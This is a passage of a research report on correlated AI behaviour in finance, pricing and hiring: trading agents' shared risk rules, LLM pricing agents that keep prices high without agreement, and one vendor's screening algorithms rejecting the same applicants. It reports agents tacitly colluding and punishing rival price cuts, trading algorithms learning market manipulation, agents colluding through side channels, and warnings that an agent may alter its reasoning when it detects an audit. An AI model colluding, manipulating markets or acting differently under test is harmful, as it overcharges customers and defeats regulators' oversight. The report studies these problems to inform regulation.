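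An honest agent in this simulation could have told its client exactly what it would do if volatility doubled. It could also have warned that the client would get a poor price if many other agents followed the same rule. The company running the agent wrote the rule, so nobody would need to solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) to learn it. But the agent couldn't have said how many agents at other companies would sell that day, and each company could have counted only its own agents.

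### Why more providers did not help

Kohli tested remedies by rerunning the same simulated markets with one change at a time. The table shows how each remedy changed the main measure of market-wide falls when agents held 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular providers | No measurable change |
| Strong random noise in each agent's opinions | 12% larger |
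| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Trades spread over ten days | 36% smaller |
| Different risk-rule settings for different agents | 52% smaller |
| A cap on the agents' combined trading on heavy days | 27% to 59% smaller |
| Five-day trades, different settings and a cap | 63% smaller |

Adding providers made the agents' opinions more varied, but every agent still measured the same volatility and applied the same rule to it. If the settings vary, one agent might start to sell when volatility reaches 20% and another when it reaches 25%. Spreading trades over several days gives new buyers time to arrive. A cap limits the total directly, but the strictest version was in force on more than half of all days. When combined with varied settings and spread-out trades, a moderate cap was needed on only 0.7% of days, and the clients' risk-adjusted returns were not measurably worse.

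The best remedy depends on which rule the agents follow. When every agent had a volatility target, giving them different settings reduced the falls by 65%, while slowing their trading reduced them by only 19%. When every agent had a drawdown control, slower trading reduced the falls by 34%, and different settings made no clear difference. Clients' portfolios already differed enough to reach the 15% loss that triggered the control at different times, so varying the trigger added little.

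Random noise backfired in Kohli's simulation. It changed the agents' opinions of shares but left their risk rules aligned, and the agents traded about ten times as much, which cost their clients up to 2.3% a year. By contrast, private random numbers had helped some models spread out across two servers.

Having many providers limited the market's fall when only one of them failed. Kohli gave one provider's agents a falsely pessimistic reading of the news for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the same error reached every provider, the market fell by more than 1.2% however the clients were divided among them.

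That test also shows how much the main result depends on the assumption that agents' opinions normally move money from one share to another, which is why providers matter little for market-wide selling in the simulation. Real language models might instead tell all their clients to get out of the market. In Wang and Saxena's experiment, models given one alarming headline about a company often sold nearly all their shares in it. If a headline about the whole economy had a similar effect, shared opinions could cause a market-wide sale without any risk rule, and it would matter more whether different providers' models responded differently to the headline.

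In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, propose a different remedy. They want to limit dependence on any single model before problems occur, because they argue mathematically that adding more agents cannot dilute the risk from a model they all share and that monitoring cannot remove it. Kohli presents the simulation as qualifying this advice, but the two papers disagree less than that suggests. Nagaraj and Lee are mainly concerned with a fault in the shared model, and Kohli's test of a failing provider supports them on that. Limiting dependence on one model would do little about risk rules that several companies copy from the same textbook. Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are illustrative, so they can't be used to tell which danger is larger.

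### Warnings and observed events

Central bankers have described these dangers mostly as possibilities. In the 30 June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents that respond alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. Breeden asked whether each firm uses its models well, and also whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what agents do. Breeden suggested exploring controls that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a crash. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on simulations to find out which features of agents lead to herding.

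Jonathan Hall is a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system. In October 2025 he told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

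The committee published its own assessment two weeks later. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's concern that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, even if each agent works as intended. The committee thought that agents had only limited use so far in the most important financial functions. The Bank and another British regulator published a survey of firms in October. Of the firms that completed it in full, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

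The Bank has also reported an actual sell-off, in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The report notes that many hedge funds use borrowed money to follow similar strategies in government bonds. According to the Bank's market intelligence, funds that were reducing their borrowing contributed to a rise in the interest rates on French government bonds, meaning the bonds' prices fell. The effect on other countries' bonds was limited. The report does not attribute this episode to AI, but the episode shows that similar strategies can move a major market, as they did in 2007, whether people or AI systems choose the trades.

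Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, looked for signs of AI-driven similarity in the quarterly share holdings of 10,957 American investment institutions from 2013 to 2024. Among institutions they classify as relying on AI, returns were spread about as widely in market stress as in calm periods (a ratio of 1.08). Among the others, the spread was 41% wider in stress. Meng and Chen's model predicts this pattern if AI users share the same errors in good times and bad. They estimate that the similarity makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger, but they calculated that range by putting estimates into their model, not by observing a crash with and without AI. Quarterly records can't show whether institutions sold in the same hour or even the same week.

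## Pricing agents that keep prices high without an agreement

When rival companies all keep their prices high, they earn more and their customers pay more. Companies that agree to do this form a cartel, which is illegal in most countries. In tacit collusion, companies keep prices high without an agreement because each expects its rivals to respond if it cuts its price. Pricing software can behave this way even if nobody designed it to.

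### Why a seller might not cut its price

Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost them $2 each, and every morning each shop picks a price in whole dollars. A shop's daily sales are

10 − 3 × (its own price) + 2 × (the other shop's price).

The competitive price is $4. If both shops charge it, each sells six units and earns $12, and neither can earn more by changing its price alone. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both shops would choose, is $6. If both charge it, each sells only four units but earns $16.

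At $6, each shop has a reason to cut its price. If one drops to $5 while the other stays at $6, it earns $21 that day and the other earns $8. But if the other shop responds by charging $4 for two days, and the first shop's best reply is to match that price, the first shop earns 21 + 12 + 12 = $45 over the three days, compared with $48 if it had stayed at $6. The cut would have paid if the response had lasted only one day ($33 against $32), or if the other shop had taken two days to notice ($66 against $64 over four days).

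Sellers can therefore keep prices high without talking to each other if they see each other's prices, care about future profits, and expect a price cut to provoke a long enough response. A program can learn by trial and error that price cuts lead to periods of low profit, and a language model can infer this from text about business in its training data.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high through trial and error. The algorithms used Q-learning, as did some of the AI investors in the mutual fund experiment. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts, without communicating. After a punishment, they returned to the high price.

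Other economists have questioned how much of this is coordination. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) cites studies in which prices stayed high because the algorithms had not tried enough alternatives. Q-learning also needs long, costly training and is easy for competitors to exploit, so companies had little reason to use it.

### Language models that set prices

Language models need no special training to set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent set its own firm's price and received both firms' prices for up to 100 past rounds, its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous round. The researchers did not give it the demand formula or tell it that its rival was an AI.

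Each unit cost 1. If s is the share of potential customers who buy from one firm when both charge the same price, p, then the competitive price solves

p = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − s),

and the monopoly price solves

p = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − 2s).

The formulas differ because a single owner of both firms doesn't mind if a customer switches from one to the other. The solutions are about 1.47 and 1.92.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, running 21 pairs of agents with each. Both told the agent to maximize long-run profit. The profit prompt repeated this goal and told the agent not to undermine profitability. The undercutting prompt encouraged riskier experiments and mentioned that a firm usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds with the undercutting prompt. They were substantially higher with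 the profit prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the two firms' combined profits came close to the highest possible.

The remark about undercutting gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the profit prompt whether a lower price usually sells more, they said yes in all 20 trials. The wording seems to have changed what the agents focused on. It is also hard to predict which wording will help. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits hardly changed prices, although it should make a price cut more tempting, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans.

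The latest version of the paper, from August 2026, repeats the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. Prices averaged 1.79, with a median of 1.72, so a much more capable model still charged well above the competitive price.

### Plans to avoid a price war

The agents' plans partly explain these prices. Of 88,419 sentences in the plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and Fish and colleagues' text analysis classified 221 of those as expressing a wish to avoid one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt. One such plan was to "avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war".

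A model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choices, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the agents' plans affected their prices. They reset the simulations to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and let it choose a price again. The new prices were 0.039 higher on average. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. They erased the insights in both cases, so that can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The plans therefore affect prices, although each change was less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

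The agents' prices are also consistent with mild punishment of rivals for lower prices. With the profit prompt, an agent's next price was about one cent lower when a rival's price was ten cents lower, and part of the reduction carried over into later rounds. With the undercutting prompt, the agent's next price was only about a fifth of a cent lower.

### Other models and mixed markets

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and only partly reproduced the results. The profit prompt again led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt, but the average price under the undercutting prompt was below the competitive level. Garra also tested three remedies, with seven runs for each prompt. The first was a warning in the prompt that the market was monitored. The second deducted expected damages from the profits of firms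 that overcharged, without telling the agents why. The third added another seller that set random prices around the old competitive price.

| Condition | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, undercutting prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Deducted damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Additional seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

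Instructing pricing agents not to collude has had mixed results. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5-mini colluded less when told to avoid collusion, but Lee cites an experiment in which a ban in the prompt did not reduce it.

Keppo and colleagues mainly tested whether differences between sellers break up collusion. Two patient agents running DeepSeek-R1 charged 22% more than the competitive price. This fell to 10% when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices. Both results fit the example of the two shops, in which a price cut is profitable for a seller that ignores the future or has a rival that is slow to notice. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference (21%), because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Prices were 36% above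 the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five.

Lee tested inexpensive models from four companies, with four sellers in each market, and measured how much of the extra profit from monopoly pricing the sellers captured. In the example of the two shops, that extra profit is $4 a day each, so shops that earned $15 each instead of $12 would capture 75% of it. Sellers captured 79% in markets with only Claude Haiku 4.5, 72% in those with only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 24% in those with only DeepSeek's model. They captured none in markets with only GPT-5 nano, where prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove away so many buyers that profits fell.

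Mixing the models did not reliably help customers. Only markets with all four models were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini tended to raise prices in mixed markets, but Claude and DeepSeek charged slightly less and earned more. An investigator who assumed that the most profitable seller was driving up prices could therefore blame the wrong one.

### Speculators that hold back

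Tacit collusion can also occur in financial markets, as cautious trading. Suppose a few speculators know that a share is worth more than its price. If they all buy heavily, the price rises quickly and they compete away their own profit. A cartel would buy less. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that trading algorithms learned to hold back without any agreement or communication. As a result, prices reflected less of what the speculators knew, and the market became less liquid, so others found it harder to trade without moving the price.

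*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), presented at a European Central Bank conference, describes two ways the algorithms reached this result. When there was little random trading, a large price movement suggested that someone had traded too aggressively. The algorithms learned that such a movement would set off aggressive trading by the others, so they held back. When there was a lot of random trading, they held back because a few unlucky losses had put them off aggressive trading, a learning bias like the hot stove effect in the mutual fund experiment. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". Between these extremes, the algorithms did not collude.

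In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the same researchers later studied algorithms that can plan ahead. Some other investors in this study buy because the price is rising and sell because it is falling. When there are enough of these investors, the planning algorithms learn to push the price up together, draw the investors in, and then sell to them. The algorithms can also do the reverse with a falling price. They learn this form of market manipulation without communicating.

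Goldstein argues that these findings should hold in real markets because an algorithm can't distinguish a simulated market from a real one. This inference seems hasty, since what an algorithm learns depends on the traders around it, which were also simulated in these experiments. Checking the result in a real market would be difficult because, as Goldstein notes, researchers have no data showing which traders use which algorithms.

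### Petrol stations and apartments

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Lee summarizes a study by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This is consistent with high prices depending on both sellers responding to each other. Assad and colleagues had no list of stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices and may have misclassified some.

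The study also can't show whether the software had learned to punish price cuts or just reacted very fast. If one shop in the earlier example always matched the other's cut within minutes, the other could never earn $21 in a day, and neither shop would need a strategy of punishment to keep prices high. Lee cites a study of pricing technology by Brown and MacKay, which found that prices can rise for all sellers when only some of them can update prices quickly.

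RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to many competing landlords and has used private data from them to do so. The software has therefore drawn on much more information than any one landlord has, whereas the agents in the experiments saw only each other's prices. In a study of American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019, the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings using such software raised rents more in booms and lowered them more in slumps, so some of the effect came from better forecasting. They also found signs of coordination, which they estimated cost renters about $25 a month per apartment. In December 2024, White House economists estimated the average cost at $70 a month. Both estimates depend on a model of what rents would have been under competition.

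### The law on pricing software

American antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors, and renters who sued RealPage and many landlords alleged that they had one. Angeion Group's official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, describes a fund of $359,925,000 for people who rented apartments priced with RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that the court has now approved the settlement, and quotes a legal expert who says this is "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing.

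Governments brought their own cases. In November 2025, the US Justice Department announced a proposed settlement under which RealPage's software would stop using competitors' private data to calculate rents. The company could still train its models on such data once it was at least a year old. Landlords have been settling separately. The property manager Willow Bridge reached a deal with the Justice Department (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*). LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*).

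New York and California changed their laws on pricing software in October 2025. New York barred landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several owners to recommend prices, and RealPage sued the following month to block the law. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, covers all industries. It prohibits companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy and from coercing others into adopting the prices the algorithm recommends.

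These rules fit a shared adviser better than they fit the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment. If two shops use separate agents that read each other's public prices, the shops have pooled no private data and made no agreement, so they would probably break neither state's law. Agents that can send messages might make an agreement themselves. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents colluded by communicating through other channels. They also quote a Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, who told companies that "the model did it" is no substitute for understanding their pricing software.

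### Questioning a seller's agent

A pricing agent knows more about the harm it contributes to than an instance that sells one client's shares. It sees its rival's prices, and it may know that it is keeping its own price up to avoid retaliation. An honest agent could tell its owner this if asked. The owner would learn much less from reading its plans. Fish and colleagues' agents wrote 25,200 plans (two agents in each of 42 runs of 300 rounds), and only 239 sentences mentioned a price war, so at least 99% of the plans did not. A solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) could reveal an agent's motive for keeping its price up when its plan leaves that out.

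The agent would have more trouble reporting how much customers were overpaying. A price of 1.79 is 79% above cost, but even the competitive price is 47% above cost. To work out the competitive price, the agents would need to know demand and the rival's costs, and they knew neither. They could try to estimate demand from past sales, but if prices have been stable for months, the agents can't learn much from those sales about how much customers would buy at lower prices.

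Even a full and honest account of the agent's motive might not tell a regulator whether it was colluding. Careful human managers also avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues cite research in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while others were more eager to undercut rivals. If a shop stays at $6 because it fears retaliation, it will give the same reason whether or not the rival would have retaliated. An algorithm that has stopped trying low prices because of bad luck may have no expectation of punishment to report, but its customers still pay too much.

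General questions work even less well. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no. That answer could be honest, since the agents in their experiment never made an agreement.

*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared the written reasoning of nine models with how they set prices. Some models that charged high prices stated a cooperative intention, so a regulator who read their reasoning could have spotted it. GPT-5 charged more than the competitive price, but its account of which prices influenced its own was largely accurate, so a check for dishonest reasoning would have given it a low priority. Lee and Park conclude that regulators have to audit the actual prices.

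Testing an agent can distinguish between some explanations for its high price that questioning leaves open. A regulator could give a copy of the agent the same market history but tell it that its rival's price is fixed at $6. If the copy then cuts its own price to $5, the agent had probably kept its price up because it expected its rival to respond to a cut. If the copy stays at $6, the agent may habitually charge high prices or have misjudged demand. Lee and Park suggest probes of this kind, using hypothetical moves by competitors, but warn that an agent may change its reasoning if it detects the test. The test is still better than asking the agent what it would do, because language models have been unreliable at predicting their own behaviour, as Fish and colleagues note.

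The test needs only one seller's agent, but the market price depends on both sellers' agents. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, agents with the profit prompt charged less when their rival had the undercutting prompt, so the same agent could go unnoticed in one town and contribute to an overcharge in another. To find the overcharge, a regulator needs every seller's prices, along with estimates of costs and demand. Lee and Park point out that such an audit may be unable to attribute high prices to any particular agent. Tests of the individual agents could help with that. If both sellers use the same company's model, that company may already have both agents' plans, but it would need a reason and permission to compare them.

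## Job applicants screened by one vendor's algorithms

A company that supplies algorithms to many competing firms may hold records showing patterns that none of those firms can see. One such vendor, pymetrics, let outside researchers study its records of about 4.2 million job applications, which it screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Each applicant had a single identification number, so the researchers could follow a person from one employer to the next.

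Employers that share a vendor form an algorithmic monoculture. In the strict form, a single algorithm dominates a whole sector. Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that a weaker form is more typical, in which algorithms "made in similar ways using similar data" reach similar decisions. The pymetrics algorithms were classifiers that produced a score, not language models, but their records show what can happen when closely related systems repeatedly judge the same people.

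### How a better algorithm can leave every firm worse off

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if everyone plants the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can also do harm when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. A firm can rank applicants with its own recruiters, who work independently of the other firm's, or with a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

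In a simplified version of the problem, one applicant is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. The algorithm ranks the outstanding applicant first 70% of the time and near the bottom otherwise. Each firm's recruiters rank that person first 50% of the time. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
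|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

If both firms use recruiters, the firm that hires first has a 50% chance of hiring the outstanding applicant. The second has a 25% chance, because its recruiters must spot an applicant the first firm's recruiters missed. The average is 37.5%. If both firms use the algorithm, the first has a 70% chance and the second has none, because either the first has already hired the applicant or the second gets the same mistaken ranking. The average is then 35%.

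A firm is more likely to hire the outstanding applicant if it switches to the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both switch. Each firm's chance then falls from 37.5% to 35%, and the chance that neither hires the applicant rises from 25% to 30%.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a trap exists however accurate the recruiters are, provided two conditions hold. The first is that a firm hiring second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. The second is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on each is better, on average, than the second candidate on the same ranking. A committee filling two jobs should then draw up a new ranking after its first hire, because the new top candidate will tend to be better than the original runner-up. Firms that share an algorithm lose this benefit because they all choose from the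 same ranking.

The conditions don't always hold. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and under another, with 15 candidates, it can help. The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are also mostly small. In one example with three firms, the average quality of a hire falls from about 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another with two firms, total quality falls by about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

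The vendor could truthfully tell each firm that the algorithm is more accurate than its recruiters, even when both firms would do better without it. To discover this loss, someone would have to compare the hires at both firms with and without the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that the loss could persist unnoticed because no sudden failure draws attention to it.

### Games, scores and stored results

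*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed the pymetrics data, which cover 1,746 positions and nearly 3.4 million people. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

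On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of a position's applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these applications as rejected. The employer made the final decision, but a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, far too many for people to read them all. The records don't include the employers' decisions, so some applicants counted as rejected may have got an interview.

An applicant could get the same result from two employers for two reasons. The first is that 42 models served positions at more than one company, so a person who failed at one company would automatically fail at another that used the same model. Few applicants applied to such a pair. Far more often, the employers used different models that scored the same game results. Because pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, one bad performance counted in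 every application the person made to pymetrics clients during that time.

### Turned down everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues use the term systemic rejection for what happens to an applicant who fails at every position they apply for. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% failed at all four. If every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figure would be

0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 ≈ 3%.

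That comparison is only rough, because some positions are much harder to get than others. A person who applies for four very selective jobs is likely to fail at all of them even if the decisions have nothing to do with each other. The paper therefore calculates a more careful independence baseline. For each applicant, it multiplies the rejection rates of the particular positions that person chose, then averages the results over all applicants:

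baseline = average of (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k),

where k is the number of applications and each r is one position's rejection rate. The observed rate of systemic rejection was significantly above this baseline for every number of applications. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% failed at all ten. Only 522 people sent exactly ten applications, so that figure represents about 21 of them.

The baseline allows for differences between positions but not between applicants. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and fail 20% of the time, while the other half are weak and fail 63.6% of the time, so the average is still 41.8%. Even if four employers judge each person separately, about 8% of applicants will fail at all four, nearly all of them weak. An excess over the baseline could therefore mean that the models make the same mistakes, or that they correctly reject the same unsuitable applicants.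 Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were.

Bommasani and colleagues tested the baseline on data from the largest earlier study of first-round hiring decisions. Between 2019 and 2021, the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large American companies, which, as far as anyone knows, did not all use the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues grouped applications with the same name and personal characteristics, as if one person had sent them. Among the "people" with two applications, 58.2% heard back from neither employer, compared with a baseline of 57.7%. A statistical test across all numbers of applications found no significant difference from independence.

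Bommasani and colleagues infer that the excess in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of screening by one vendor. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, which left no strong or weak candidates for employers to agree about. Real applicants differ, and employers screening separately might also all reject some of the same people. A fairer comparison would put the same real applicants through many employers' own screening and through one vendor's.

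People who send many applications may also be unusual, because someone who keeps failing has more reason to keep applying. That would raise the rate of systemic rejection among them. The paper's simulation avoids this problem. Because a pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same game results, the researchers could ask the company to score people for jobs they had never applied for. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and obtained results for 939 of them on 495 models. None of the 939 failed every model, though the least successful passed only 52.

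Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers then limited each person to models that shared at least one other applicant with a model the person had actually faced, an average of 145 models per person. When they drew models at random from these sets, people needed 25 applications before the chance of failing everywhere fell below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. The figure of 25 is an average over everyone. The least successful applicant, who passed on about 11% of all the models, would still have roughly a 6% chance of failing on 25 models chosen at random. Passing only meant that a recruiter might look at the application, so getting an interview would take more applications.

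Suppose an honest language model had done this screening, with a separate instance for each employer. An instance could have told an applicant which game results lowered their score. If it knew that pymetrics stored those results, it could also have warned that other clients would use them. But it could not have said how many other employers had already rejected the applicant. The vendor could have worked this out at any time, since it had every score and every identification number.

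### An average that passes the test

Pooling the records revealed systemic rejection, but it also helped to hide a different harm. American regulators use a "four-fifths rule" to decide whether to scrutinize a hiring process for discrimination. They compare the share of each group that an employer selects with the share of the most-selected group. If the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant, the process has an adverse impact on that group. Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it does not prove that the employer broke the law.

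Across its clients, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, and researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar results. But the rule applies to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues tested individual positions, 10.62% of them (82 of the 772 with enough data) showed adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.32% of positions showed adverse impact, and these received 14.74% of that group's applications.

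Averaging across positions can hide a few bad ones. Suppose a vendor serves ten positions, each with equal numbers of Black and White applicants. At nine of them, it recommends 60% of White applicants and 57% of Black applicants. At the tenth, it recommends 60% and 30%. The ratio at the tenth position is 0.5, a clear failure, but the pooled rates are 60% and 54.3%, a ratio of about 0.9.

Opposite biases can also cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Dilution probably mattered more than cancellation in the actual data, because only four positions showed adverse impact on White applicants.

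The disparities are unlikely to have arisen by chance from testing so many positions. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for that, and without the correction the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants would be 17.6%. They may have missed some disparities, since about 60% of applicants did not state their race. If the algorithms for the affected positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 40,800 more applications from Black and Asian applicants would have gone forward.

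The models received no names or information about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each one during training. Sarah Bana, another of the researchers, told Smith that the study has no causal evidence, but guessed that behaviour in the games was a proxy for race. Someone close to poverty might take fewer risks with a balloon, for example. Bana also pointed out that the models learned from employers' existing staff, who may not have been very diverse. A screening model's output could show that cautious play lowered a score. But data from the games alone can't show that caution was more common in one group, or that the model's results for a position failed the four-fifths rule. To find that out, somebody has to compare many of the model's decisions with the applicants' race.

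An employer with that information could have made the comparison for its own positions. Bana suspects that many didn't, because buyers tend to trust a product that has passed an audit. New York City requires audits of hiring algorithms, but the example calculation in its guidance appears to combine data from different positions and employers, which could hide the same disparities. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

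Pooled records are useful only if someone breaks them down correctly. The researchers had to link each person's results across employers to find systemic rejection and analyze each position separately to find adverse impact, because a single success rate for the whole system would have shown neither.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Employers might hope to avoid these problems by buying from different vendors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much language models differ. They used the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to about 14,000 questions from another. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

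On the second leaderboard, every question had three wrong answers, so two models guessing at random would give the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both missed. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On the first leaderboard, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, so a customer who bought both for variety would have gained almost none. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

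Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The paper estimates that, on the second leaderboard, two models from different companies shared a wrong answer about 60% of the time if both had average accuracy, and about 74% of the time if both were one standard deviation above average. Accurate models may agree more partly because they tend to miss only the hard questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong answer, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Ross and colleagues' trading experiment found a similar link between capability and agreement.

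Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate hiring. In one simulation, every firm had the same job to fill and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same quarter, and the other 75% would get no interviews. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get none. When 20 firms used a variety of language models, about 20% of applicants got none.

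Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so 20% is not an error rate. The newest models tested date from 2024. If agreement has kept rising with accuracy since then, today's models would exclude more of the same people, but the experiment can't show whether it has.

### Does a shared ranking put more people out of work?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan (2026) argue that critics have exaggerated the danger to applicants. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper on firms that share an algorithm. The two point out that an applicant rejected by one firm may still be hired by the next, even if both use the same ranking, because the first firm hires the top candidate and the runner-up gets the second job. If the number of jobs is fixed and firms fill them all, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share a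 ranking.

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) argues that a shared algorithm doesn't change how many applicants end up without a job, because the number of jobs is fixed. The argument is correct given its assumptions, and it is consistent with the finding that more people are rejected by every firm when firms share an algorithm. Suppose six people apply to three firms, each with one job, and each firm's algorithm screens out half of them. With a shared algorithm, the same three people fail at every firm. With independent algorithms, each person has a one-in-eight chance of failing at all three, so on average fewer than one person does. In both cases, three people are left without a job because there are only three jobs.

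Hedden and Raghavan allow an exception when firms hire everyone above a fixed score, since the number of jobs then depends on the algorithms. The vendor, pymetrics, used a fixed pass mark to decide whom to recommend, not whom to hire. Its data show that some people repeatedly failed the first stage, but they can't show that the vendor increased unemployment because they don't record who was hired.

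Researchers also disagree about whether failing at the first stage matters in itself. Creel has argued that applicants whom an algorithm screens out never had a real chance at the job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the championship when the season began. They accept that an interview can give a person practice and confidence, but think that passing the first stage usually does little good for someone who doesn't get the job. This seems right for a single application but less convincing for someone who fails ten times in a row. Bommasani and colleagues note that repeated rejection may lead people to stop looking for work.

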